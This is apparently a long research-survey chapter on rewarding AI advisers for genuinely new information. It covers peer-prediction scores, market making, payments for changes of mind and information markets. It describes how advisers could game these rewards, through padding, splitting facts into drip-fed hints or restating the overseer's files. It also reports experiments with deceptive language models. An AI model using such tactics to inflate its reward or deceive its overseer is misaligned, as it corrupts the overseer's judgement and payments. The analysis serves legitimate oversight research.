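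One possible adaptation keeps the task fixed and changes the private material. The overseer would compare reruns on the same update and log with runs on the same update and other logs that could have accompanied it. By the same argument about waiting times, the payment would average I(Z;A|X), the information the answer gives about the log Z once the task X is known. Copying or processing the overseer's files would then earn nothing. But somebody would have to control which log the adviser sees, and the payment would depend on how much the answer reveals about the log, whether or not that information matters. In the running example, reporting which way the log points would earn 0.918 bits, although the report gives only 0.275 bits of information about the fault.

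## Scoring written answers for new information

Most useful advice comes in sentences, whose probabilities an overseer can't get by counting matches. A language model can supply these probabilities because it gives one to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

### From token probabilities to a score

Let A be the answer that the overseer wants to score and Y a *reference*, such as another adviser's answer to the same question. The overseer runs a language model over the reference twice, once with A in the prompt and once without it, and subtracts:

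score = log₂ P(Y|A) − log₂ P(Y).

An answer scores well if it makes the reference easier to predict. The reference doesn't have to be correct or complete. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the scores over many questions average out to the mutual information I(A;Y) between the answer and the reference, as in peer prediction with simpler answers.

If the model's probabilities are inaccurate, the average score is I(A;Y) − D₁ + D₀. Here D₁ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of references and the model's forecast when the prompt contains the answer, and D₀ is the same divergence when it doesn't. If the model predicts references badly without the answer, D₀ is large and any answer can improve the forecast more, so the overseer pays too much. The overseer also pays too much when it stops its baseline early.

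To remove credit for what it already knows, the overseer adds a *synopsis* S, a text that sets out this knowledge, to both prompts:

score = log₂ P(Y|A,S) − log₂ P(Y|S).

The average is now I(A;Y|S). Suppose a reference on a software update has two sentences. The first says that the update no longer opens old documents, which the overseer's change notes already imply. The second reports a crash on large files, which the second adviser found in a private test. With nothing else in the prompt, the model gives the sentences probabilities of 1/64 and 1/256, or log probabilities of −6 and −8 bits. An answer that makes the first point raises the first probability to 1/2, and one that makes the second point raises the second to 1/4. The change notes alone raise them to 1/2 and 1/128.

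| The adviser's answer | Log-probability of the reference, no synopsis | Score | Log-probability with the synopsis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Old documents | −9 | 5 | −8 | 0 |
| Crash | −8 | 6 | −3 | 5 |
| Both | −3 | 11 | −3 | 5 |

Restating the change notes earns 5 of the 11 bits available without the synopsis, and nothing with it. The synopsis has to be in both prompts. Adding it only to the prompt without the answer would be score subtraction again, which leaves incentives unchanged. Every score would fall by 6 bits, and an adviser who restated the notes would still earn 5 bits more than one who stayed silent.

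The scoring model removes credit only for what it can infer from the synopsis as it predicts the reference. If it takes several steps of reasoning to infer the loss of old documents from the change notes, the model might give that sentence a probability of 1/32 instead of 1/2, and restating the conclusion would earn 4 bits. An overseer should therefore write its conclusions into the synopsis rather than rely on the raw files.

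### Reviews of research papers

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, introduced the synopsis mechanism for reviews of research papers, with the paper's abstract as the synopsis. They score a review by the log-probability a language model assigns to another reviewer's report given that review, and leave out the second term, which the reviewer can't influence. They consider reviewers who do nothing, look only at the surface, or read the paper properly. If a superficial review contains only what follows from the abstract, and the language model predicts accurately, the synopsis lowers the review's expected score to that of no review. The careful review keeps its advantage over the superficial one. A lazy reviewer who also glances at the figures will still have a higher expected score than one who submits no review.

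Two reviews can also help predict each other because they have the same style. Lu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite each review in a standard form before Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model, computed the probabilities. For models that don't reveal token probabilities, they suggest getting a rougher estimate by splitting the reference into separate judgments and asking a model to rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly the review contradicts or supports each one.

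The mechanism was tested on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference. In 500 random draws, a human review was scored against another human review of the same paper, then the first was replaced with a review that GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had written from the paper.

| Replacement | Average fall in score, no synopsis | Standard deviation | Average fall with the abstract | Standard deviation |
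|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 review | 10.0 | 19.3 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4 review | 2.9 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.7 |

For GPT-4, adding the abstract raised the average fall in score and reduced the noise. An overseer would need about 30 reviews with the abstract, or about 200 without it, for the average fall to reach two standard errors. Single scores are still unreliable. If the differences follow a normal curve, the human review scores higher than the GPT-4 review 64% of the time with the abstract and 56% without it.

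The experiment was meant to measure effort, and it used human, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviews to represent three levels of it. They represent effort poorly because the AI reviews were based on the full paper and the references were all human. Part of the gap may be due to human reviewers raising the same kinds of points as one another.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned the mechanism into a quality measure called GEM, which keeps both terms of the score. On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, GEM had a rank correlation of 0.43 with an instructor's grades, and GEM-S, the version with a synopsis, had 0.48. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when asked to grade the reviews directly.

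The order changed when human reviews of ICLR 2023 papers, written by people who had presumably read them, were replaced with reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet had invented from the abstract alone. Measured in standard deviations of the scores, the average GEM score fell by 0.19 and the average GEM-S score by 0.57, while GPT-4o's average grade rose by 0.72. This is close to a direct test of whether a score rewards computation the overseer could redo, since any overseer with the abstract and a language model could have produced the invented reviews.

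How much credit remains depends on what goes into the synopsis. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues also had several language models review the ICLR papers. Some of the larger models beat the human average under GEM, and under GEM-S with the abstract as synopsis. When the synopsis also included a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. The researchers suggest that the models had earned points for repeating what the authors admitted, which human reviewers tend to leave out. An overseer who can read the paper would not want to pay for that. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may well have changed, but the example shows that a short synopsis can still leave a lot of credit for material the overseer could derive.

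They also warn that the references must contain original human information. If every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might receive the highest score, because copies of a model predict one another well.

### Asking whether two answers have the same source

Most commercial models don't reveal the token probabilities that GEM needs. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) replaces them with yes-or-no judgments from a language model, the *critic*, on whether two answers concern the same source. Some pairs are real, and others are shuffled so that the two answers concern different sources. The score is the share of real pairs that the critic accepts plus the share of shuffled pairs that it rejects, minus one, so random guessing scores zero on average. If the critic accepts 80% of the real pairs and rejects 90% of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.8 + 0.9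 − 1 = 0.7.

This score, *TVD-MI*, estimates a relative of mutual information that measures how far the joint probabilities p(a,y) of pairs of answers are from what independence would give:

½ × Σ |p(a,y) − p(a)p(y)|.

*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that any critic's average score is a lower bound on this quantity, and that the best possible critic reaches it. The quantity can't exceed 1, which makes it easier to certify than Shannon information. Robertson and Koyejo prove limits for methods that know only which answers recur and have no prior knowledge of their distribution. With 100 pairs of answers, such a method could reliably certify at most about 18 bits of Shannon information in the worst case, and it would have to double the number of pairs to certify two more. (This allows the limit a 10% chance of failing, besides the method's own error rate.)

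Advisers can't raise the true value by garbling what they know, as with other forms of mutual information. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that this protection can fail when advisers add shared but unhelpful material. For example, two advisers who only repeated each update's change notes would score close to the maximum of 1, because the notes differ from one update to the next. The overseer could avoid this by shuffling answers only among updates with nearly the same notes.

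*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a different correction, which conditions on answers sampled from a language model. Its results suggest that one sample is not enough. On a dataset of preference judgments, two GPT-4 answers still had a TVD-MI of 0.26 after conditioning on a third, compared with 0.05 for random reports. An overseer that uses a copy of the adviser's model as its baseline should therefore sample the copy several times.

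In tests across ten domains, Robertson and Koyejo used their scores to distinguish pairs of faithful answers from pairs in which one answer was faulty. They measured success by the chance that a faithful pair outscores a faulty one, where guessing gives 0.5. When they altered the answers to mislead the scorer, TVD-MI achieved 0.70 to 0.77, while language models asked to judge quality achieved 0.54 to 0.67. These experiments measured how faithfully an answer preserved its source, so an overseer who already had the source might have learned nothing new from an answer with a perfect score.

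### Refilled sentences and reviews written from the abstract

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared these measures on seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. They applied six *degradations*, which remove or corrupt information and should lower the score:

- replace the answer with one from a different task;
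- delete every other sentence;
- delete every other sentence and have a language model fill the gaps from the remaining text;
- have a language model write a new answer from weak context, such as the paper's abstract, a news story's opening or the question alone;
- compress the answer to about a tenth of its length;
- reverse its verdict.

They also applied six *manipulations*, which add no information and should not raise the score. A language model rephrased the answer, or made its opinions more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. The sixth added meaningless filler. Not every change suited every dataset.

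A new measure, tested alongside GEM and TVD-MI, applies the TVD-MI idea to single statements. A language model splits the reference into separate claims, and the critic decides which claims the answer supports. The score is the share of claims supported in the answer's own reference minus the share supported in references from other tasks. For example, an answer that supports three of four claims in its own reference and one of eight in unrelated ones scores 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625.

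The table counts each method's failures. A method fails a degradation test if its average score does not fall significantly, and it fails a manipulation test if its average score rises significantly. The last four rows show language models that graded answers directly against a reference.

| Method | Refilled sentences (7 tests) | Answers from weak context (6) | All degradations (37) | All manipulations (30) |
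|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI on whole answers | 2 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI by statement | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 2 | 4 | 10 | 26 |

The judges agreed best with human ratings. For example, on one set of student reviews, GPT-5-mini reached a rank correlation of 0.63, while GEM and the statement measure each reached about 0.47. But the judges were easy to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge and none as the critic in the statement measure, so the choice of model doesn't explain the judges' weakness.

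Both TVD-MI on whole answers and the statement measure passed every manipulation test, but this is stronger evidence for the statement measure. A measure passes whenever its score shows no significant rise, so a noisy measure passes easily. TVD-MI on whole answers often had confidence intervals about twice as wide as the statement measure's, and it missed 15 of the 37 degradations, while the statement measure missed 3.

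Refilling the gaps tests whether an adviser can earn money by padding. The model that fills them has only the remaining half of the answer and its own general knowledge, so an overseer with that half and a similar model could have produced anything the refilled sentences add. On LFQA-E, a dataset of long answers to questions, the standardized score fell by 0.10 under GEM, 0.22 under TVD-MI on whole answers and 0.19 under the statement measure. The judges' grades fell by between 0.13 and 0.39, so they were about as sensitive to this degradation as the three measures were. On medical answers, however, the score under TVD-MI on whole answers rose by 0.19.

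In the earlier experiment with ICLR 2023 reviews, deleting half the sentences lowered GPT-4o's grades by 1.29, but the grades fell by only 0.42 when GPT-4o filled the gaps, so padding recovered about two thirds of the loss. Padding recovered about a quarter of the loss under GEM, where the fall shrank from 0.40 to 0.31, and about half under GEM-S, where it shrank from 0.41 to 0.21. The abstract does little to prevent this because the padding comes from the rest of the review.

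Answers written from weak context are a harder test, and every method failed at least half the time. On the summarization dataset SPACE, all the information measures fell sharply for these answers, by 0.84 to 1.22. On the two question-answering datasets, none of the measures fell significantly. The judges graded these answers higher, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.69 on LFQA-E and 1.18 on the medical questions, and GPT-5-mini by 0.51 and 1.01.

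Xu, Lu and colleagues count this as a failure of the judges, but the judges may have been right about quality, since some of the replacement answers could have been better than the originals. An overseer paying for new information should still not pay for them, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them from the question, and the overseer has the question and can run the same model itself. A reward for new information should therefore score these answers differently from a reward for quality, so it should not be evaluated by its agreement with human ratings of quality.

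GEM detected reviews written from the abstract alone for 2023 papers but not for ICLR 2026 papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 probably writes a more plausible review from an abstract than Claude 3 Sonnet did. Some of the 2026 reviewers may also have used AI, which would make their reports easier to predict from an AI-written review. A synopsis is the natural remedy, but Xu, Lu and colleagues tested no measure that uses one. The overseer could easily adapt the statement measure by deleting from the reference, before scoring, every claim that its own conclusions already support. In the software example, this would remove the sentence about old documents and leave the claim about the crash.

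Each of these tests covers a fixed list of changes, but a model in training will search for whatever raises its reward. The theory guarantees that no alteration can raise the average score by more than 2ε if the measure's average is within ε of the true information for the original answer and every altered version. This is because the true information can't rise, and each of the two average scores can be wrong by at most ε. But nobody knows ε for untried alterations.

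### A small model that scores larger ones

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply this kind of pressure to such a score by training a model on it. Their version doesn't use a synopsis. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A separate and usually smaller model, the *expert*, predicts one participant's answer with and without another participant's answer in the prompt. The participant whose answer was in the prompt earns the difference in log-probability.

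In the training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one with instructions to deceive, answered questions from a pool of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, with about one sixtieth as many parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without any correct answers in the training signal. Training on grades from a judge worked less well, even when the judge was a 7B model.

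Further experiments tested how well the score distinguishes honest answers from deceptive ones as the participants become larger than the expert. Experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion. Judges did worse than chance on deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the gap widened and still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

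Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can work out most of the answer alone, so another participant's answer changes its prediction little. A weak expert has to rely on that answer, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage. An overseer should therefore be cautious about using the score to pay for new information. The baseline is the expert's forecast without help, and a 135-million-parameter model can derive very little. This weakness makes deception easy to see, but it also means that the overseer pays for reasoning it could have done itself with a better model.

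A stronger expert would give a fairer baseline, but the score became less reliable with larger experts. Qiu and colleagues measured how well scores correlated with correct answers for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
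| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative ones. With a 7B expert, correct answers scored slightly worse on average than incorrect ones. Model size doesn't fully explain the results either. In another comparison, the 7B version of Qwen2.5 scored honest answers from the 1.5B version above deceptive ones on 81% of questions, although the expert was the larger model. With 7B participants, the 3B version did so on only 44%. An overseer should therefore test each candidate expert on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

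An answer's score also depends on whether the other participants are honest. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive, though a participant could still expect to gain overall by switching to honesty.

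These experiments measured honesty and correctness. The participants all saw the same questions and none had a private document, so they could differ only in their reasoning and in what their weights contained. The results by subject suggest that the score tracks accuracy better for reasoning than for facts, which is a problem for an overseer who wants to buy facts. Across groups of related subjects, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

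## Paying for changes of mind and inspecting before paying

An overseer with no outcome to wait for and no second adviser can still observe whether an answer changed its mind. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace considers a buyer with a yes-or-no question and an expert who has a lot of evidence but may withhold some of it. The buyer can verify that each piece of evidence is genuine, but the expert could probably make a case for either answer by choosing what to show. Grace suggests paying the expert a fixed sum every time the buyer changes its mind within an agreed period.

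An expert who wants the money has no reason to stop showing evidence while the buyer holds the wrong answer. If the buyer currently says no but all the evidence would lead them to yes, showing the rest earns one more payment. Grace adds that the buyer needn't respond perfectly to evidence, because some chance of a change of mind is enough to make the rest worth showing. The final answer is still only as good as the expert's evidence, and the buyer must be able to take it all in, so an expert with 10,000 pages may have no way to collect that last payment.

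The buyer could cheat by listening to everything and never admitting a change of mind. To prevent this, Grace would tie the buyer's official belief to an action or bet that takes effect if the period ends without further evidence. A company whose official verdict is that an update is sound would then have to release it. The expert may also gain from misleading the buyer, so the payments must be large enough to outweigh that gain.

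When the overseer pays for each change of mind, the amount it pays has little to do with how much it learns. Suppose the overseer thinks a fault is 45% likely, and the expert has ten memos that each double the odds of a fault and ten that each halve them. The memos cancel out, so seeing them all at once would leave the overseer at 45%. But the expert can show them one at a time, alternating between the two kinds, and move the overseer to 62% and back ten times. At $300 a change, the overseer pays $6,000 for the twenty changes and ends with the belief it started with.

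### Splitting one fact into many hints

Evan Hubinger (2020) reports in *AI safety via market making* that Paul Christiano eventually rejected Grace's proposal because a seller who plans ahead would split its information into arbitrarily small pieces.

Paying for the size of each change instead of the number of changes doesn't solve this. Suppose the seller knows for certain whether there is a fault, and the overseer starts out believing there is one with probability 0.5. Telling the overseer at once moves its belief by 0.5. But the seller could release noisy hints that each move the belief up or down by 0.1, until the belief reaches 0 or 1. This takes 25 hints on average, so the total movement averages 2.5, five times as much. If each hint moves the belief by 0.05, the averages are 100 hints and a total movement of 5.

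Paying for the square of each movement would remove the gain. One jump of 0.5 earns 0.25, and 25 steps of 0.1 also earn 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. This works because a well-calibrated belief is as likely to drift up as down, so successive changes are uncorrelated and their squares add up to the same average however finely the seller divides the fact. But it assumes that the overseer interprets each hint correctly, including the seller's reasons for choosing it. If the seller can pick hints freely and the overseer doesn't recognize why they were picked, the seller can still move the belief back and forth.

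### Bets on what the overseer would conclude

Christiano proposes that when an overseer is short of time, two advisers who disagree bet on which of them the overseer would side with after hearing the arguments. If one refuses the bet, the overseer can settle the question without hearing the arguments.

Both advisers may be confident enough to accept poor odds, such as staking $200 to win $100. The overseer can then take both bets, collect $200 from the loser and pay $100 to the winner, so it makes $100 whatever it decides. It raises the stakes until either the advisers' odds converge or the guaranteed profit covers the cost of its time. If the odds converge, the overseer adopts them as its answer. Otherwise, it hears the arguments.

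The advisers can also bet on parts of an argument. If they disagree about the number of trees in North America, they can bet on each country, then on one side of the Mississippi, and eventually on a single hill, where the overseer can check the count. They can bet with points that stand for minutes of the overseer's attention, and an adviser who runs out of points can't make further claims. To keep luck from deciding the result, the stake on each of N similar claims should be at most 1/√N of all the points, which is a tenth for 100 claims.

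Disagreement costs the advisers money, so they have a reason to do more research together before they involve the overseer. If both work through the overseer's files, they may agree on the odds, and the overseer gets the conclusion they derived without paying for it. But advisers who share a mistake may also agree, and then the overseer won't hear the argument that might have exposed it.

### Market making

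Hubinger turns payment for changes of mind into a method of training AI models. One model, M, predicts what a human will believe after seeing all the arguments. A second model, the *trader*, looks for an argument that will change M's prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

1. M predicts the probability that the human will finally give to yes.
2. The trader, which can query M, produces an argument.
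3. M reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions settle or the agreed number of rounds is over.
5. The human reads all the arguments and states a final probability r.

During training, the trader's reward grows with the distance between M's predictions before and after the trader's argument. M receives a penalty at every step for predicting r badly, for instance with the log score. After training, the developer discards the trader and uses M to answer questions.

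The name comes from an analogy with a betting market. If yes shares cost 50 cents and a trader has an argument that will raise the price to 90 cents, the trader earns a profit of 80 cents on each dollar spent. If the price doesn't change even though traders could profit this way, that suggests none of them has an argument that would change it.

Hubinger avoids drip-feeding by requiring a short-sighted trader, which chooses each argument only for its immediate effect and so reveals at once everything that pushes M's prediction in its chosen direction. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage because other proposals for safe training also need some form of short-sightedness. An inspector only has to find out whether the trader plans several steps ahead at all. With a system trained on whole debates, the inspector would have to find out how far ahead it plans, which seems harder.

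It is less clear how to train such a trader. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* imagines many coin tosses that both models can see. The human can look at only one coin at a time and counts every unseen coin as half a head, so each coin the trader reveals moves the human's estimate by half a head. If M predicted the true total from the beginning, the trader would never earn anything. It can earn more by revealing coins at random, so that M can't predict what the human will have seen. Hubinger replies that a trader which takes account of how its habits affected M's earlier predictions isn't short-sighted in the intended sense. The commenter asks how anyone would train a short-sighted one, and Hubinger agrees that it would need an extra constraint on training, which may or may not work.

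Another of the commenter's examples contains no private facts. Both models and the human have a list of numbers, but the human can add only two at a time. For 1,024 numbers, a debate could find an error in the total in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the list, whereas market making would need 1,023 additions. Hubinger responds that the trader could cite M's predictions for each half of the list, so that the human checks only one addition. M then has to be right about longer lists if it is right about shorter ones. The commenter objects that outside arithmetic there may be no obvious simpler case, and the citations could form a circle. For example, M's claim that 8 − 5 = 2 might rest on its claim that 2 + 5 = 8, which rests on the first claim.

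### Who earns money from unread files

Grace's payments, Christiano's bets and Hubinger's market making all reward an adviser for restating the overseer's files if the overseer hasn't read them. In the software update example, the files justify a probability of 0.7 and the log moves it to 0.9 or 0.3. Suppose the overseer releases an update unless a fault is more than 60% likely. The table gives the adviser's average earnings when the overseer hasn't read its files and starts at 0.5, and when it has read them and starts at 0.7. The movement columns show the trader's reward in market making if M's predictions follow the overseer's beliefs.

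| What the adviser sends | Changes of verdict, files unread | Changes of verdict, files read | Movement, files unread | Movement, files read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The derivation | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| The log | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| The derivation, then the log | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

If the files are unread, an adviser paid per change of verdict earns more from the derivation than from the log. Its earnings also depend on the order of the messages. When the log points away from a fault, sending it first earns nothing, because the verdict stays at "release" after both messages. Sending the derivation first changes the verdict to "hold", and the log then changes it back, so the adviser is paid twice.

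When advisers bet against each other, the loser pays the winner. An adviser who has read the files knows that they will lead the overseer to hold the update, and can win $100 from an adviser who is only guessing. If the overseer reads the files first and announces its verdict, nobody will take that bet.

In market making, M can do part of the overseer's reading. Once M has learned to work through the files before its first prediction, the trader can no longer change that prediction by restating them, so it gets no reward for doing so. But training still rewards M for every derivation that helps it predict the human's final belief, and M is the model the developer keeps.

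### Experiments with market making

Early tests have used existing models without training them for their roles. Holmes's 2024 paper *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* showed that open-weight models can act as M and the trader, but did not yet implement the training steps.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the full cycle on 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Each model gave a first judgment with a probability, then a copy of it argued for whatever would shift that probability most, and the model judged again. This repeated until the model had made ten judgments or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first judgment to the last for each family of models, in percentage points.

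| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, 20 of them in the GPT and Llama families. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came mostly from its 70B model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three Llama models gained one point on average. Among the Qwen models, the 8B version gained between 11 and 18 points on every set, and the smallest gained almost nothing. Gho and colleagues suggest that very small models can't use the arguments, and that large ones have less room to improve because their first answers are better.

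Since the two roles used the same model and neither had a private document, the gains must come from further reasoning. An overseer that could run the model once could have run the whole exchange. The comparison also doesn't show that the exchange is better than ordinary reflection. Showing that would require letting the model reconsider its answer alone with the same amount of computing. The stopping rule can also be satisfied while the verdict is still changing, as with judgments of 0.42, 0.51 and 0.60, which fall on both sides of 0.5.

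### Reading an offer before buying it

All these schemes require the adviser to reveal its evidence before the overseer has paid. An outside seller may refuse, because buyers who have seen the information no longer need to buy it. But buyers can't tell what information is worth until they see it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now known as the *inspection paradox*.

An AI buyer can read an offer and then forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) introduces a simulated market built on this idea, the *Information Bazaar*. A buyer agent, a language model with a question and a budget, posts a request. Vendor agents reply with whole passages and their prices. The buyer agent reads the passages, pays for the ones it wants, and erases the rest from its memory before writing an answer. It can use what it has bought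 to ask further questions.

The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. Llama 2 wrote each question from a particular passage, the *gold passage*, so Rahaman and colleagues knew which purchase would answer it. They compared buyers that could read the passages with buyers that saw only the titles of papers and sections. Buyers that could read bought the gold passage and nothing else more often, by 18 percentage points for Llama 2 (70B), 17 for GPT-4 and 5 for GPT-3.5. They also got better answers for the same money, especially when they spent more. Buyers that saw only titles stopped getting better answers after spending about $50 of the market's credits.

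Another test offered the models two rewordings of the same passage, so buying both wasted money. When the prices were equal, GPT-4 and Llama 2 avoided the duplicate, while GPT-3.5 did so only if the prompt told it to simulate an argument between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. When one rewording cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes. These models are several generations old, so current ones may well do better.

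The duplicate test is close to what an overseer needs, but it compares offers only with each other, not with the buyer's own files. The buyer agent chooses by relevance and price, so it would also pay for a passage it could have worked out itself. An overseer could adapt the market by entering its own conclusions as an offer priced at zero. A buyer agent that reliably avoids duplicates would then refuse to pay for a restatement of those conclusions.

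Sellers will show their goods only if they believe that the buyer will forget. In the Bazaar, whoever runs the market controls the buyer agents. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, consider buyers who control their own agents. They add an imaginary pill to the standard mathematical description of a game. A player can take it in view of the others to erase chosen memories. Trade becomes possible because the seller can show an offer first, knowing that the buyer will forget it if they reject it.

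An AI system might secretly keep a copy of the information instead of forgetting it. Schlegel and Sun suggest running the buyer inside a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor that lets outsiders verify which program is running. They cite a performance loss of at most 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, but acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such environments, for example by timing memory accesses. A developer training its own adviser doesn't need this protection, because the adviser can't withhold its answer to protect a sale.

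### Why the reader can't also set the baseline

Forgetting has a second use, in training as well as in trade. The copy that reads an offer can't also run the baseline, because hindsight makes answers look easy to find. Suppose the answer is that line 212 of the new code divides by zero when a file is empty. A copy that reads this will see at once that it follows from the code, but one that hasn't read it might spend two hours on other parts of the update and never look at line 212.

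The overseer therefore needs at least two copies. One runs the baseline without seeing the offer. The other reads and checks the offer, compares it with the first copy's answer and decides what to pay. If the second copy rejects the offer, the overseer deletes that copy.

The unaided copy must not see the advertisement either. A title such as "Division by zero on empty files" contains most of the answer, and even an offer to sell a fault report is evidence that a fault exists.

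The decision whether to buy can also reveal information. In the running example, the overseer has read its files and plans to hold the update. If its reading copy buys the log only when the log would reverse this verdict, a refusal reveals that the log points to a fault. The overseer can then raise its estimated probability of a fault from 0.7 to 0.9 without paying. Such a refusal happens two times in three. To avoid this, the buyer can agree in advance to pay the log's average value of 0.275 bits whichever way the log points, provided the reading copy confirms that it is genuine.

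### When context changes the value of a fact

A buyer that reads an offer still can't see what the seller left out. In the earlier example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, the buyer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 after one fact and falls to 0.2 after a second. Its expected gain is 0.311 nats with the first fact alone and 0.044 with both (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits). A copy of the buyer that inspects only the first fact will therefore overvalue it.

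In theory, the buyer could learn something from the seller's silence. In the full example, when the first fact holds, the second is favourable two times out of three, and then it raises the probability to 0.5 instead of lowering it to 0.2. A seller with the favourable version would show it, because the gain would rise to 0.511 nats. So a seller who shows only the first fact probably has the unfavourable version, and an alert buyer should move to 0.2 without seeing it. Schlegel and Sun note that in the economic theory of disclosure, buyers who reason this way can force even sellers with bad news to reveal it. But the buyer has to know that the seller knows the second fact, and an overseer will rarely know what its adviser could have mentioned.

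Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead let the inspecting copy buy information about the offer. Before it decides whether to buy the first fact, it can ask the market for any information relevant to that decision, and a rival may sell it the second fact. Another copy can inspect the rival's offer in the same way, and these nested inspections can continue to a fixed depth.

The copies must remember the information they buy along the way. Suppose a buyer can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. Two offers contain the information that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. A further offer, made to help evaluate these, contains the information that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses this fact only to judge the other offers and then forgets it, the best remaining choice is rice. In the *recursive inspection protocol*, the buyer remembers every fact it has paid for, so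 it chooses boiled legumes.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before the buyer sees any offers, its expected outcome under this protocol is at least as good as under any other in which its final decision uses only information it has bought. The buyer may still regret some purchases, since it could have made the right decision without buying the facts that led it there. An overseer could also use the protocol to avoid paying for restatements of information it already has. For a small fee, a rival might point out that a $394 offer follows from three lines of the overseer's own test results.

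### Paying each message for what it adds

Markets suit sellers who already have the information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a *marginal-value reward* for training a model that has to generate its answers. Copies of the model, all with the same knowledge, take turns adding messages. After each message, the overseer records the action it would take. When no copy expects to gain by adding another message, the overseer uses everything it has read to value each recorded action. Each copy then receives the change in value from the action before its message to the action after it, minus the cost of the message.

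For a forecast scored with the log score, this is a market scoring rule that settles on the overseer's final belief. Here is what the copies earn in the example with two facts, if the messages cost nothing:

| First copy's message | Second copy's message | First copy earns (nats) | Second copy earns (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | Nothing | 0.311 | 0 |
| First fact | Second fact | −0.047 | 0.092 |
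| Both facts | Nothing | 0.044 | 0 |

If the first copy leaves out the context, the second copy earns 0.092 nats by supplying it, and the first copy loses money. The first copy therefore does best to give both facts. Revealing them one at a time doesn't help either, because the rewards telescope, as in a market scoring rule. But the number of copies must be open, because a fixed number of copies could all leave out the context and share the 0.311 nats.

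In equilibrium, the first copy sends a message that no later copy can profitably extend or refute, and the others send nothing. Of all such messages, the first copy chooses the one that looks most valuable to the overseer. A message can qualify even if a later copy could refute it, provided a further message would make that refutation unprofitable.

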